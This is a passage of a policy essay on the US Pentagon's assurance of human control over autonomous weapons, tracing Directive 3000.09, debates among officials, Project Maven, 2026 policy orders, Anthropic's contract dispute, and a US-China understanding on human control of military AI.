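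Under the fifth and sixth principles, once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it without further oversight, within authorised limits of law, space and time. Work considers the standard of appropriate human judgment met if the weapon selects a target as part of a sequence tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Having a human in or on the loop is therefore "discretionary, not mandatory". The last principle requires commanders to act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving, and calls for an investigation whenever one mistakenly attacks noncombatants.

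Work said explicitly that Directive 3000.09 had never required a human in or on the loop, although some readers thought it did. He defended this using the example of the skeets. They attack within seconds of release, so keeping a human in the loop would take 40 operators, each watching one skeet. Commanders might respond to such a rule by going back to unguided bombs, which kill more bystanders. This is a strong argument against supervising every skeet, but a much weaker one against supervising a weapon like LOCAAS, which spends part of its flight searching and could have used a data link to contact an operator. Work allows for such checkpoints "when feasible and valuable", but he doesn't require them.

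Work did not go back on his word about the bomb and the five-target missile. In both cases a person picks the targets and the machine carries out the attack, as he described in 2017 and the 2021 paper spells out. The paper's second principle goes further, because it counts the decision to activate an autonomous weapon that can itself select targets as a sufficient human decision. In 2017 he had said that the United States would not design weapons that decide what to hit. LOCAAS was such a weapon, and under the 2021 principles a commander could use one like it. The paper also makes a human in the loop optional, which cannot be reconciled with "there will always be a man in the loop" unless "in the loop" means only that somebody gave the order.

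In Work's defence, the paper describes the 2012 policy more accurately than his speeches did. He was also a private citizen when he wrote it, proposing rules for others to adopt. And his fourth principle could restrict these weapons more than it first appears, because an operator can know less about what a weapon will find when it searches a larger area or for a longer time. But people who heard him in 2016 had no reason to think that choosing a search area might count as a human decision to kill.

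### The *Vincennes* and the Patriots

Work argues for giving machines more to do because people make mistakes. He cites a study of more than 1,000 incidents in Afghanistan that harmed civilians. In about half of them, the person who decided to attack had mistaken civilians for a lawful target. The study can't show how often a machine would have made that mistake with the same information.

His main example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Work blames "cognitive overload", since the officers were dealing with enemy gunboats and possible air attack close to a commercial airway. He suggests that better automation for combining and processing data might have prevented it. The *Vincennes* was an Aegis ship, and the Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while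 members of the crew reported it descending. That supports Work's diagnosis. But his remedy is a machine that gives people a clearer picture, which is the human-machine collaboration of his original strategy and not an argument for letting the machine choose what to shoot.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Defense Science Board task force later reported that the system operated largely automatically and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. It recommended giving the operators more control. The crews were present throughout, but they were poorly placed to catch the system's mistakes.

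Scharre's 2016 slides list the 2003 Patriot shootdowns among the risks of autonomy. Work's paper does not mention them. It cites the Patriot as a supervised system that can return quickly to human control, an ability it calls especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby, and it concludes that weapons with autonomous functions "have been used safely and reliably in combat for eight decades".

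## What became of the framing and the assurance after 2016?

Work's colleagues disagreed about where to draw the line while he was still in office. In a January 2016 conversation, General Paul Selva, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described what he called the "terminator conundrum", the question of what happens when a machine that can kill also has an intelligence of its own and nobody knows for certain what it will do. Brookings' transcript, *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), records his call for a national and international debate on whether to cross that line.

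The moderator suggested that a mine set to detonate at a certain sound was already an early version of such a weapon. Selva disagreed, calling it "robotic, but not intelligent", because engineers had specified the signal it responds to and tested what it would do. He would let a learning weapon work out the signal and identify the target, but a human would have to decide whether to attack.

Selva sorted weapons by how predictable their software is, whereas Directive 3000.09 sorts them by what the human does. The two tests can give different results. LOCAAS, a loitering weapon that searched for any target in its library, is autonomous under the directive but might have passed Selva's test as a weapon with known rules.

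### Kendall's doubt and the Army's reply

Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, challenged Work more directly at an Army conference in August 2016. According to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?*, he had recently seen an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed by itself, then waited for a person to shoot. Automating that last step would take "nothing", he said, and other countries would do it. He feared that rivals who worried less about killing civilians would decide faster. Kendall said Work might be right that people with machines would make better decisions than machines alone, but he didn't know to what extent or for how long.

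The second doubt does more damage to Work's position. If human-machine teams make better decisions than machines alone, a ruthless rival that leaves decisions to machines may only make its mistakes sooner. But if machines alone become better, keeping a human in charge means losing battles, and only ethics can justify the assurance. Work had mostly avoided choosing between ethics and effectiveness by presenting human control as serving both. The experiments on human-AI teams support Kendall for tasks where the machine is the stronger partner.

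Army leaders answered him the same day. Patrick Murphy, the Army's under secretary, said that protecting people was part of the American soldier's character and that the Army would not compromise on it. General David Perkins, who ran Army training and doctrine, pointed out that an artillery shell is already autonomous once it leaves the tube. If a school bus drives in front of it, nobody can call it back. The Army therefore has people judge the risk beforehand by studying where civilians are likely to be and how often the weapon misses, then writing rules of engagement. Perkins thought the same process could cover weapons with far more autonomy. But a shell lands roughly where someone aimed it, while a weapon that searches for its target can also pick the wrong object, so the people writing the rules have much more to foresee.

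Kendall told the conference that "our policy is there has to be meaningful human control over lethal systems". Campaigners for a treaty use the phrase "meaningful human control", but the 2012 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The mistake is striking because Kendall held one of the three posts whose approval the directive required for an autonomous weapon. A Pentagon spokesman later told Breaking Defense that Kendall had never suggested that the department should or would change its policies.

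### What survived of the Third Offset

The term "Third Offset" soon disappeared. The public summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, the next administration's main planning document, does not mention it but does promise broad investment in autonomy, AI and machine learning.

Work's most lasting contribution was probably a memo of 26 April 2017 that created a team called Project Maven. Its first job was to apply machine learning to drone video from the campaign against Islamic State, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, describes Maven as "a non-lethal application with lethal implications", since the software finds possible targets and people decide what to do about them. Maven was an example of human-machine collaboration, the advisory part of Work's plan, and was clearly consistent with his assurance.

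Maven then grew into the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, who holds Work's old job, made it a program of record, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It is now in effect the backbone of the Pentagon's effort to connect all the services' sensors and weapons.

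The National Security Commission on AI, with Work as vice chairman, published its final report in March 2021. As in its January draft, the commission opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because nobody could verify that Russia and China were complying. It considered existing American procedures adequate as long as a human commander or operator authorised the weapon's use, but it did not insist that a human choose each target.

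In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter China's larger numbers. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, suggested that the programme might force the Pentagon to answer the question Selva had asked. Replicator did not change the rules on lethal force, but the military can't easily give each of several thousand drones its own crew, which makes it harder to keep a human in the loop for each one.

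The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since replaced Replicator. CSIS puts the group's first budget, in late 2025, at $225 million and the request for fiscal 2027 at roughly $54 billion. The Third Offset request for fiscal 2017 was $3.6 billion. The two requests don't cover the same things, but autonomy no longer depends on small demonstration projects.

The war in Ukraine has partially tested Work's theory about democracies and autocracies. CSIS reports that Russia has come closest to a fully autonomous attack drone, the V2U, and that Western ethical and regulatory limits do not constrain it. Work and Kendall expected this. But CSIS also describes Russian drone units using software that civilians built to meet the demands of front-line troops, which doesn't fit Work's picture of an authoritarian army that distrusts its people. And each side still typically needs three to six people to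 hit one target with one small drone, largely because the machines can't yet work without them.

### Is "appropriate" too loose?

Campaigners object that the directive's central word has no fixed meaning. Human Rights Watch points to dozens of countries that have expressed interest in a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and requiring such control over all others. In a review of the 2023 directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic concluded that it could make these weapons easier to develop. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a more specific proposal in 2021, urging governments to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. The directive contains some limits of this kind, but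 it leaves officials to decide how strict those limits should be for each weapon.

The US government has defended the looseness as deliberate. In a 2018 paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, type of warfare and situation. This is reasonable, since a torpedo in deep water and a drone over a city don't need the same supervision. But outsiders can judge a flexible standard only by seeing how officials apply it, and the Pentagon has published very little about that.

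In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through the directive's senior review. Either no programme had needed the review or the department had waived it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. Congress now requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver. These requirements let lawmakers check on the department but don't determine which weapons it can approve.

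A former official from the office that rewrote the directive argued in War on the Rocks that people had misread the original. Advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was "stockpiling killer robots in the basement", while many people inside the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were prohibited.

Assurances like Work's probably encouraged the second mistake. In Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), a regular speaker at defence conferences reports losing count of the officials who told worried audiences that policy would always keep a human in the loop. Policy has never done so. The version of Work's assurance that survived was the short one he gave the New York Times in October 2016, which left out the exceptions he usually added.

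### What five seconds would buy

Other critics accept that a person approves every target but question how much control that approval provides. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in April 2026 that supervision turns into "rubber-stamping" when people trust the machine too much and have too little time. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that have to react faster.

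Those exceptions make the proposal look a lot like Work's original position with a number added. The proposal would suit a weapon like LOCAAS better than the skeets of the CBU-105, and a drone whose radio link was jammed couldn't contact an operator. The group recognises that jamming is the strongest argument for autonomy, but also that it prevents anyone from stopping a mistake.

A person needs accurate information as well as time to judge a target. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That averages one attack every 86 seconds, but many teams work at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. In the war's early days the United States also mistakenly struck a girls' school, which it had labelled a military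 facility, reportedly because of outdated data. An officer given five more seconds with the same wrong label would probably still approve the strike.

By September, critics were arguing at a hearing in Washington that AI targeting may move too fast for people to authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Even if they are right, the Pentagon can truthfully say that a person authorised each attack. Work's assurance concerned who holds lethal authority and set no standard for how well that person must understand the target.

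The CSIS study proposes treating command software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human action. This would close a gap before the military automates the last step, but it wouldn't cover a system in which an officer still clicks to approve. A House committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would cover an earlier stage by directing the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change".

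### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command. It also requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not require a human decision before an attack. Its section on accountability makes commanders answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, and does not mention lethal force.

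The order also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from the loop in decisions about using nuclear weapons. A classified annex to Trump's order may address the subject, but the public text doesn't.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, worried that a hurried update could weaken testing and human judgment. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he thought Congress should write the human role in decisions on force into law. But Gallego also fears that taking people out of the decision would make it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war. A perfectly reliable weapon might increase that risk.

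The Pentagon answered the worries with the old assurance. An official told NOTUS that the department was "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop. Two months earlier, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) had pointed out that the requirement for human judgment does not mean a human must be in the loop.

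The deadline fell on 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for a modest revision of the definitions. It isn't publicly clear whether the Pentagon has since finished the update, and the January 2023 text is the latest version known to have been issued. The Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days but doesn't need their consent.

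The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill would make some of this harder to undo. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the draft would write the review process into law and require that people can supervise weapons and stop them. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Work's 2021 principles required less, because they left human supervision optional. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its draft would still let a machine choose targets. In the summer, Liang considered it uncertain whether the draft would become law.

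In a speech on 30 September, Hegseth also announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Its mission, according to a memo of 30 November, is to build and sustain "unmanned capabilities" cheaply and at scale. Planners want it working by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They need legislation to create it, but according to their memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

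Despite its name, a command for unmanned weapons can keep humans in control. Selva pointed out in 2016 that most "unmanned" aircraft have a pilot who sits somewhere else. The command's stated mission does not specify who will choose the targets. The number of drones it buys will probably matter more to the assurance, if the military ends up with more drones than people to fly them.

### Anthropic's refusal

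In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's AI was not reliable enough to power them. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

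Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal court in California ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

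If the Pentagon had a firm rule against giving machines lethal authority, it would have given up little by accepting Anthropic's condition on weapons. The Pentagon's refusal suggests that it wants to keep that option. It may also have objected to a supplier setting any conditions at all, and Trump's June order forbids arrangements that let a company block or disable military AI. The appeals court ruled on the risk posed by a supplier and left it to the Pentagon and Congress to decide who may choose targets. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

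### An unwritten understanding with China

Kendall's argument assumed that rivals would accept fewer limits than the United States. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would weaken Kendall's assumption, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks contained it. China's own account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

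"Involved" is a weaker word than Work used in 2016, when he said that humans would make the decisions. A commander who marks out a search area and launches a weapon is involved, and so is an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it. Without an agreed text, the two governments also have no shared definition to cite if one accuses the other of breaking its word. They went further on nuclear weapons in November 2024, when Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use them and both governments said so in their published accounts of the meeting.
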